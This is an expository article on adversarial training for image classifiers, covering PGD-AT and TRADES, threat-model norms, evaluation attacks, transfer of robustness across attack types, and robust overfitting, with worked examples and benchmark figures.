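# Distributional and Uncertainty-Aware Adversarial Training

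## What is adversarial training, and in what sense is it point-wise?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to resist inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. During training, an attack algorithm alters the training images, and the network learns to give the altered images their correct labels. The method matters because a change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong label. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification. The danger is greatest where somebody gains from the error, as when a malware author slightly modifies a file so that a detector passes it as benign. Many defences have failed once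 stronger attacks appeared, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few that nobody had yet defeated.

The classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, nearly always the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is 0.11 at $p_y = 0.9$ and 2.30 at $p_y = 0.1$.

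### Threat models and norms

The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make to an input. Without such a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In Croce and Hein's formulation, one picks a distance $d$ and a radius $\epsilon$, and the attacker may use any valid image $z$ with $d(x,z) \le \epsilon$. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly but labels $z$ incorrectly, $z$ is an adversarial example. An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, or reuse examples that fooled a different network.

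The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation $\delta = z - x$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Much of the literature uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, so each colour value may move up or down by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps.

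The two norms allow quite different changes, and neither set of allowed changes contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use on the same images. An attacker with that $\ell_2$ radius can instead change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits. Both norms are conventions, and Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

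### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replace the ordinary average loss with the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation in $S$ that gives the highest loss on one image. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that make even this highest loss low. The formula is appealing because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small, the loss is small for every perturbation in $S$, so no attack restricted to $S$ can succeed.

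For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so an attack algorithm has to approximate it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

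The run begins at a random point in the allowed set around the clean image. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction and rate at which each value would raise the loss. It keeps only the sign of each component and moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the allowed set. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm this means clipping each value back to within $\epsilon$ of its clean value, and into the range from 0 to 1. (The procedure climbs the loss; the name comes from descent on the negative loss.)

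A two-pixel image can illustrate how PGD works. Suppose the clean image is (0.50, 0.30), with $\epsilon = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, and the loss near this image is $0.5 + 40\,\delta_1\delta_2$. The gradient is then $(40\,\delta_2,\ 40\,\delta_1)$. Starting from the random perturbation (0.03, 0.01), PGD runs as follows.

| Step | Gradient | Perturbation after signed step | After projection | Loss |
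|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.03, 0.01) | 0.51 |
| 1 | (0.4, 1.2) | (0.07, 0.05) | (0.07, 0.05) | 0.64 |
| 2 | (2.0, 2.8) | (0.11, 0.09) | (0.10, 0.09) | 0.86 |
| 3 | (3.6, 4.0) | (0.14, 0.13) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.90 |

In step 1, the second gradient component is three times the first, but both pixels move by 0.04 because the update uses only the sign of each component. The projection first has an effect in step 2. The attacked image is (0.60, 0.40), and the probability of the correct class has fallen from 0.61 to 0.41. Since there are only two classes, the predicted label flips.

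The attack needs a random start because both gradient components are zero at the clean image, so a run that began there would never move. The starting point also affects the result. A run that begins at (−0.02, −0.03) climbs to the opposite corner, (−0.10, −0.10), where the loss is also 0.90, so the same attack on the same image can give two different adversarial examples.

### PGD-AT and TRADES

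Two training losses serve as the baselines for nearly everything that followed. PGD-AT is the direct implementation of the min-max objective. For each training image $x_i$ the attack produces an altered image $\hat{x}_i$, and the trainer updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the altered images alone:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the network's predicted probabilities. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, which explains most of the method's cost.

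TRADES, the work of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keeps the clean image in the loss. In the notation now common it reads

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \cdot \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ is the quantity that Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$. (The order of the two arguments varies. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) has the adversarial prediction first, and Zhang and colleagues allow either.) The inner maximisation again runs by PGD, only on the divergence in place of the cross-entropy. At the clean image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible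 value, and so is its gradient. The attack therefore starts from the clean image plus a little Gaussian noise, for the same reason as in the two-pixel case.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. PGD-AT counts only the attacked image, so its loss is 0.51. TRADES adds a clean term of 0.22 to a penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence, which is 0.092. With $\beta = 1$, the total is 0.31 and the penalty makes up less than a third of it. With $\beta = 6$, a common setting, the total is 0.77 and the penalty makes up about 70 per cent. The weight $\beta$ therefore sets how much fit to the clean labels the trainer gives up to keep predictions the same under attack.

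The theory behind TRADES splits the error under attack into natural error and boundary error. The natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. The clean term in the TRADES loss stands in for the natural error, and the penalty stands in for the boundary error.

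Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs on a line, cut into intervals of length $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate. A classifier that matches every label makes no natural errors, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can always cause an error. A classifier that labels every input positive is right half the time, and no attack changes its output. TRADES tends to the first classifier as $\beta$ goes to zero and to the second as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The example shows that natural accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it is artificial because the true label changes within the attacker's radius, which a threat model for images is supposed to rule out.

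The TRADES penalty does not use the label, so if the network misclassifies the clean image, the penalty pulls the adversarial prediction towards a wrong answer.

### Where the one-to-one mapping enters

PGD-AT and TRADES are point-wise in that they pair each clean example with one adversarial counterpart, found by one run of an attack. The inner maximum, however, ranges over a whole set of images. Even if only whole brightness steps are allowed, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings at a radius of 8/255, which makes about $10^{3780}$ images around a single photograph. For each weight update, PGD-AT uses only the image at which the attack stopped, not the intermediate images it passed through. TRADES likewise compares one clean image with one attacked image.

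Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives some justification for training on a single point. It implies that if the attack finds the true maximiser, the trainer can use the gradient of the loss at that point alone to update the weights and lower the worst-case loss. But the theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks provide neither. PGD stops at a local maximum. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the maxima lay far apart in the allowed set but had similar losses, much like the two corners in the two-pixel example. The point used in training is therefore one of many that are about equally harmful, and the random start determines which one.

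The adversarial example computed for each image changes over a training run. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because the next pass over the data draws a new random start anyway. An image used in 100 passes contributes 100 attacked versions, each computed against the network's weights at that moment. "Point-wise" therefore describes a single update, in which the network trains against one adversarial example per image, rather than the whole run. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, nonetheless argue that the point-by-point scheme overfits the classifier to isolated examples.

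### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the usual tests

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, so it depends on which attack is used. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for that threat model. Three tests are common in the literature.

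PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps on the cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps on CIFAR-10 and Zhang and colleagues with ten, so PGD-20 mostly tests whether a longer run of the training attack does more damage. It can overestimate robustness when the gaps between logits are large. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no decision, but it turns a gap of 2 between the top two logits into 200. The probabilities of the wrong classes then become too small to store in single precision, and the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is exactly zero. The attack cannot move, so the network looks robust. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients give an attack no useful direction although adversarial examples exist.

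The Carlini–Wagner test (CW) replaces the loss. The original $\ell_2$ attack looks for the smallest change that works. As *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets it out, the attack minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant times a term built from the logits. In papers on adversarial training, CW often means something simpler, namely PGD within the usual radius on the loss

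$$-z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. This loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient does not fade as the network grows confident. Mądry and colleagues ran the test in this form. It shows whether robustness depends on the attacker using the cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum standard for new defences. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One maximises the cross-entropy. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and maximises a ratio of logit gaps. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, which removes the blind spot just described. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes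 the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, so masked gradients do not hinder it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose that among ten images, all classified correctly when clean, one attack breaks the first four and another breaks the third through sixth. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60 per cent, but together they give 40 per cent.

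### Three senses of "attack type"

PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack differ in algorithm and loss, but in the usual comparison all three stay within the set of perturbations allowed during training. An "unseen attack" can mean a new algorithm or loss within that set, or a good deal more, so it helps to distinguish three cases.

A new attack can use a different search algorithm within the same threat model, with the same allowed changes, as when a network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 faces Square Attack at 8/255. Training on the min-max objective should give robustness to such an attack to the extent that it lowers the inner maximum. If the network fails, the training attack missed harmful points inside the allowed set. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng et al., 2020) uses "unseen attacks" in this sense and, in a footnote, distinguishes it from robustness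 across threat models.

The attacker may use a different norm or radius from the one used in training, such as an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, or an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 16/255 instead of 8/255. A smaller radius in the same norm is not an extension, because the changes allowed in training already include it. For a larger radius, or a norm whose set extends outside the original one, the training objective gives no guarantee, even if it is solved perfectly.

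An attacker can also make another kind of change, such as rotating, translating or recolouring the image. Zhang and colleagues call rotations, translations and deformations unrestricted attacks, in contrast to perturbations with a bounded norm. Shifting a picture by one pixel is harmless to a human viewer, but along a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixel values by the full range from 0 to 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. A radius large enough to include such a shift would also let the attacker turn the whole image a uniform grey.

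## How far does robustness to one attack type carry over to others?

A network trained with PGD-AT resists other attack algorithms within the same threat model almost as well as it resists PGD. At a larger radius or in another norm, it can keep most of its robustness, some of it or none, depending on the norms and the data. Training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations hardly helps against rotations and shifts, but it helps somewhat against other changes such as warps and simulated weather. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) points out that this matters because developers are unlikely to know every attack their system will face. The measurements below date from 2019 to 2023.

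### Another algorithm in the same ball

Dong and colleagues' 2020 paper on adversarial distributions compared networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using six white-box attacks: FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, PGD with momentum, CW, and an attack on the network's internal features. In the last column of the table, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all six. All figures are percentages.

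| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | Feature attack | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM examples | 93.8 | 79.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 77.4 | 70.9 | 58.5 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| PGD-AT | 86.9 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 48.3 |

The network trained on FGSM examples looks the most robust of the three under FGSM, but 20 steps of PGD reduce its accuracy almost to zero. Feature scattering, an alternative to PGD-AT, beats PGD-AT by about 20 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 11 on the combined test of all six attacks. PGD-AT scores less than two points lower on the combined test than under PGD-20. Two PGD-AT networks can differ by more than that, since the one Mądry and colleagues released scored 44.9 on the combined test and the one Dong and colleagues trained scored 48.3.

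The PGD-AT network showed no sign of masked gradients when tested with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby images. If masked gradients had explained the network's robustness, SPSA should have done more damage than PGD, because it doesn't use the network's own gradients. SPSA left robust accuracy at 60.7 per cent with 256 samples per estimate and 54.4 per cent with 2,048. Of the six white-box attacks, only the single-step FGSM did less damage than SPSA did with 2,048 samples.

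Other defences have fared worse when the attack algorithm changed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, uses AutoAttack as its standard test because, in a large study, AutoAttack showed that almost all the original publications re-examined had overestimated robustness. Robustness to one attack may therefore not carry over to others within the ball for a new method, even though it carries over well for PGD-AT, whose training attack searches the ball fairly well.

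### A larger radius

An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 12/255 contains the ball of radius 8/255, so the true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, measured how well training at one radius protects a network across a range of radii. They adversarially trained 48 networks against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

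Their score, called UAR, compares a network $M$ with the best that adversarial training against the same attack $A$ can do:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$. In the denominator, $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)$ is the highest accuracy at size $\epsilon_k$ that Kang and colleagues obtained by training against $A$ itself, at whichever training size worked best. If a network's six accuracies add up to 180 and the six best ones to 360, its score is 50. A score near 100 means the network does about as well against $A$ as networks trained against $A$ itself.

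The table shows some of the ImageNet-100 results, with radii in brightness steps out of 255. The last column gives the average score over six attacks that were not used to train any of these networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, $\ell_\infty$ | UAR, $\ell_2$ | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
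| $\ell_\infty$, radius 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The $\ell_\infty$ score covers radii of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Training at a radius of one step raises the score from 7.3 to 46.4 and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. Five of the six test radii are larger than the training radius, and 46.4 is slightly more than half of the best $\ell_\infty$ score in the table, so robustness partly carries over to larger radii. Training at 16 steps reaches the best score but lowers clean accuracy by about 12 points.

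These scores are more useful for comparing networks than for judging how safe any of them is. Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, each aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, and these are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

### Another norm

At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, neither ball contains the other. Whether an $\ell_2$ attack stays inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball depends on how it spreads its changes. If a perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm 0.5 is spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, each value changes by $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or 2.3 brightness steps, well within the $\ell_\infty$ limit of eight. If it is spread evenly over fewer than 254 values, each one exceeds that limit, because changing 254 values by eight steps already gives a squared norm of $254 \times (8/255)^2 \approx 0.25 =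 0.5^2$.

The $\ell_\infty$ threat model thus includes the diffuse $\ell_2$ attacks but not the concentrated ones. Conversely, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 contains every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of up to 2.3 steps but only some of the larger ones. This geometry shows which perturbations the training objective covers, but only measurement can show how a network behaves on the rest.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, made the measurement on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all values. They trained wide residual networks against a single attack type each, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 or an $\ell_1$ radius of 2000/255, about 7.84. That $\ell_1$ budget can move 500 values by four brightness steps each, or seven values all the way from 0 to 1. The table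 gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, counting the worst result over several attacks of the same norm. (The two approximate figures follow from the averages that Tramèr and Boneh report.)

| Trained against | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 71.0 | 16.4 | about 9 |
| $\ell_1$ | 53.4 | 66.2 | not reported |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0 | not reported | about 83 |

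Robustness carries over better from $\ell_1$ training to $\ell_\infty$ attacks than in the other direction. The $\ell_1$-trained network reaches three quarters of the $\ell_\infty$ robustness that direct $\ell_\infty$ training gives, while the $\ell_\infty$-trained network reaches only a quarter of the $\ell_1$ robustness that direct $\ell_1$ training gives. Geometry alone would not have suggested this asymmetry, since the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball have an $\ell_1$ norm of 48, six times the $\ell_1$ budget.

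*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that random restarts might lower such figures, because Tramèr and Boneh do not mention using any for these networks. But Tramèr and Boneh do list 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 for PGD and for their own $\ell_1$ attack when they describe their evaluation.

Kang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on ImageNet-100. Training on $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 2,400 gives scores of 79.6 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 88.5 against $\ell_2$ attacks. Training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius 16 gives 89.1 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 60.0 against $\ell_2$ attacks. At a smaller $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4, the two scores are nearly equal, so the imbalance appears only as $\ell_\infty$ training grows stronger. The corners of the radius-16 ball lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6,200 from its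 center, further than any $\ell_2$ radius in the table, yet the network resists $\ell_2$ attacks less well than after training at radius 4. A larger $\ell_\infty$ ball evidently adds protection in the diffuse directions that does not extend to the concentrated ones.

#### When gradients hide the failure

Results on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, show that transfer is easy to overestimate. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 and attacked it with $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 2. Its robust accuracy against PGD was 78.1 per cent, higher than the 74.7 per cent of a network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks. Against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions and no gradients, its accuracy was 14.0 per cent. When they counted an image as correct only if the network withstood each of three attacks, its accuracy was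 11.3 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for an undefended network.

The cause is in the first layer, where the $\ell_\infty$-trained network had learned filters that output nothing until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot raise a background pixel past the threshold. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 can raise four background pixels from 0 to 1, and the filters then respond strongly. But while a pixel is below the threshold, its gradient through those filters is zero, which gives PGD no information about which four pixels to change.

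Even on one dataset, robustness can transfer fairly well to one norm and hardly at all to another. On MNIST, networks trained on $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations had almost no $\ell_\infty$ robustness, at 0.0 and 0.4 per cent respectively. Transfer between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ was much better. The $\ell_1$-trained network had 50.6 per cent robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks, compared with 71.8 per cent for direct training, and the $\ell_2$-trained network had 68.0 per cent robustness to $\ell_1$ attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for direct training.

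#### Could a network resist both norms?

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no training method can make a network robust in two norms at once. Their example is a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each of which leans only slightly towards it. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a small radius can shift all the weak features enough to make them lean towards the other class, but cannot flip the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but then has no budget left to change the weak ones.

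An input whose strong feature points to +1 while its weak features lean towards −1 could be a +1 example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or a −1 example after the $\ell_1$ attack. The classifier gives the same label in both cases, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100 per cent, the same total as for a classifier that gives every input the same label. A second theorem gives nearly the same result for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature by moving it to a different position.

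CIFAR-10 is not such an extreme case. The $\ell_1$-trained network in the table has robust accuracies of 53.4 and 66.2 per cent, which add up to 119.6. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They also object to calling poor transfer across norms overfitting, since a network that resists only $\ell_\infty$ attacks after $\ell_\infty$ training does what it was trained to do. The objection is fair, because the min-max objective gives no guarantee outside its own ball. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that one adversarial example per image was too few.

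### Rotations, warps, colour and weather

Tramèr and Boneh used an attack that tries rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, and keeps any that causes an error. On CIFAR-10, training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations raised accuracy under this attack only from 5.9 per cent to about 9, and training on rotations and shifts gave no $\ell_\infty$ robustness. On MNIST, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network reached roughly 0.2 per cent under rotations and shifts. Networks trained on both attack types averaged more than 70 per cent across the two on CIFAR-10, so the lack of transfer there does not mean that the two kinds of robustness are incompatible.

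Kang and colleagues tested a wider mix of six held-out attacks: $\ell_1$ perturbations, an elastic warp of the image, changes to its JPEG coefficients, simulated fog, simulated snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each change against the network instead of drawing it at random, for instance by choosing the intensity and direction of the snowflakes.

The best mean score after $\ell_2$ training was 50.7, compared with 14.0 without adversarial training. Scores improved substantially against every attack except fog, even against warps and snow, which look nothing like $\ell_2$ noise. But training directly on any one of these attacks gives a score above 80 against it, so transfer provides only part of the robustness a defender could get by knowing the attack in advance.

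Stronger $\ell_\infty$ training eventually reduced robustness to the held-out attacks. Between radii of 4 and 32, the $\ell_\infty$ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean score over the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the network fitting $\ell_\infty$ distortions at the expense of others. In a plain-language account of the metric, OpenAI likewise warns that robustness to a known distortion can reduce robustness to unforeseen ones. The drop in clean accuracy seems unlikely to explain the decline, although a network that misclassifies more clean images has less robustness to lose. With $\ell_2$ training at a radius of 4,800, clean accuracy was even lower, at 68.3 per cent, but the mean score was still 50.5.

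Whether robustness appears to carry over also depends heavily on the size of the attack. One $\ell_2$-trained network seemed to withstand small elastic warps, but large ones showed that its robustness had not carried over, so testing at a single size could have supported either conclusion.

### Two larger benchmarks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The attack types were $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, pixel-wise colour shifts (ReColor), small displacements of pixels (StAdv), elastic warps, two JPEG attacks, and perturbations bounded by LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception better than a norm does. A network's score on each attack was its robust accuracy divided by that of a small network trained on the same attack, multiplied by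 100.

A network trained on three norms at once had the best average over all attacks, 67.8. A network trained with TRADES on $\ell_2$ perturbations alone came second with 65.4, although its training covered less than 3 per cent of the test attacks. The comparison somewhat favours the second network, because it was larger than the reference networks and had a million extra synthetic training images. Even so, robustness from training in a single norm can carry over quite well to other attacks on average.

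The worst-case results are very different. On the attack it resisted least, the best of the 16 networks reached only 3.3 per cent of the reference accuracy, and no network did better than random guessing. This score depends on just one of 180 attacks, so a single weakness can ruin it, but an attacker who can choose the attack needs only one weakness. Elastic warps and pixel displacements were generally the hardest to resist, with best scores of 38.5 and 50.4 when averaged over attack strengths. The best network against elastic warps was trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

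Dai and colleagues also trained networks on LPIPS-bounded attacks to see what improves robustness. Extra data raised the average score but left the worst score about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst score, a decline they traced to elastic warps. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones, which Dai and colleagues attribute to larger networks overfitting the attacks used in training.

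*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested far more networks, 706, against fewer attacks. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the six unseen threat models were an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 12/255, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, two LPIPS-bounded attacks, StAdv and ReColor. Average robust accuracy across these six was 18 points lower than under the training threat model. The average drop was 22 points for $\ell_\infty$-trained ImageNet networks and 42 points for $\ell_2$-trained CIFAR-10 networks. The test was harder for the last group because its unseen threat models included an $\ell_2$ ball with twice the training radius and an $\ell_\infty$ ball whose corners lie 3.5 times the training radius from the original image.

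More robust networks lost more points. A TRADES network fell from 52.6 per cent to 26.5, and the top network on the leaderboard fell from 70.7 to 35.8. Each kept about half of its score, so about half of the progress within the training threat model carried over. Much of that carried-over progress may be against the two norm-bounded attacks among the six, however, because Li and colleagues found that robustness to norm-bounded attacks correlates poorly with robustness to the other four.

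A few methods broke the pattern. HE, which Pang and colleagues published in 2020, scored 53.8 per cent under the training threat model and averaged 46.2 per cent under the unseen ones. It therefore rose from 70th place to third when Li and colleagues ranked networks by robustness to unseen attacks and shifted data. The small drop could mean that the network resists many kinds of attack, or that attacks with fixed settings are poor at finding its weaknesses, as PGD was with the thresholds on MNIST. Attacks designed for this network would help to decide between the two explanations.

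## Why would training on one adversarial example per input generalise poorly?

A network can fail under a new attack because training used too few points from the set of allowed perturbations, or because that set was too narrow to include the new attack's perturbations. Only the first cause is evidence against training on one adversarial example per input, as PGD-AT and TRADES do, because the second would cause the same failure even if training used every point in the set.

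### Overfitting to the attack's pattern

In their 2020 paper on adversarial distributions, Dong and colleagues argue that a network trained with one attack may overfit that attack's pattern, and that one algorithm may be unable to explore the whole space of perturbations. Training on FGSM examples clearly shows the problem, since PGD-20 fools the resulting network almost every time. The evidence that PGD training has this problem is much weaker, because other attacks in the same ball reduce a PGD-AT network's accuracy little more than PGD-20 does.

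They also measured how widely PGD searches by attacking an ordinarily trained network on 100 test images. PGD perturbations of the same image, found from different random starts, were 1.56 apart on average in the $\ell_2$ norm. Samples from a distribution that they had fitted to cover more of the ball were 1.95 apart. Two perturbations that move each of 3,072 values up or down by 8/255 at random would be about 2.46 apart. PGD therefore finds different points from different starts, but covers less of the ball than it might. However, the two sets of perturbations were about equally damaging, and the network had no defence, so the measurement does not show whether a PGD-trained network is weak in the regions that PGD rarely reaches.

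### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described another failure, which they named robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes over the data. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8 per cent under ten-step PGD at 8/255. It then fell to 48.6 per cent by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Test performance rarely declines like this in ordinary training, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

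The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and on ImageNet. In the table, "best" is the highest robust test accuracy during training and "final" is the average over the last five passes. The figures are 100 minus the error rates that Rice and colleagues report.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$, best | $\ell_\infty$, final | $\ell_2$, best | $\ell_2$, final |
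|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9 per cent at its best to 49.4 per cent at the end of training. The published TRADES result, 56.6 per cent, came from a network saved near the peak. A PGD-AT network that Rice and colleagues saved at its peak reached 57.7 per cent with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. They conclude that early stopping alone matches nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had claimed over PGD-AT. Comparisons between training methods can therefore mislead if only one of the networks was stopped at its peak.

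Robust overfitting is overfitting to the training images, not to the attack. Rice and colleagues tested with PGD, the attack used in training, so only the images were new. The late fall in accuracy therefore shows that robustness on the training images carries over badly to other images, but it provides little evidence about how robustness to PGD carries over to other attacks. Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training.

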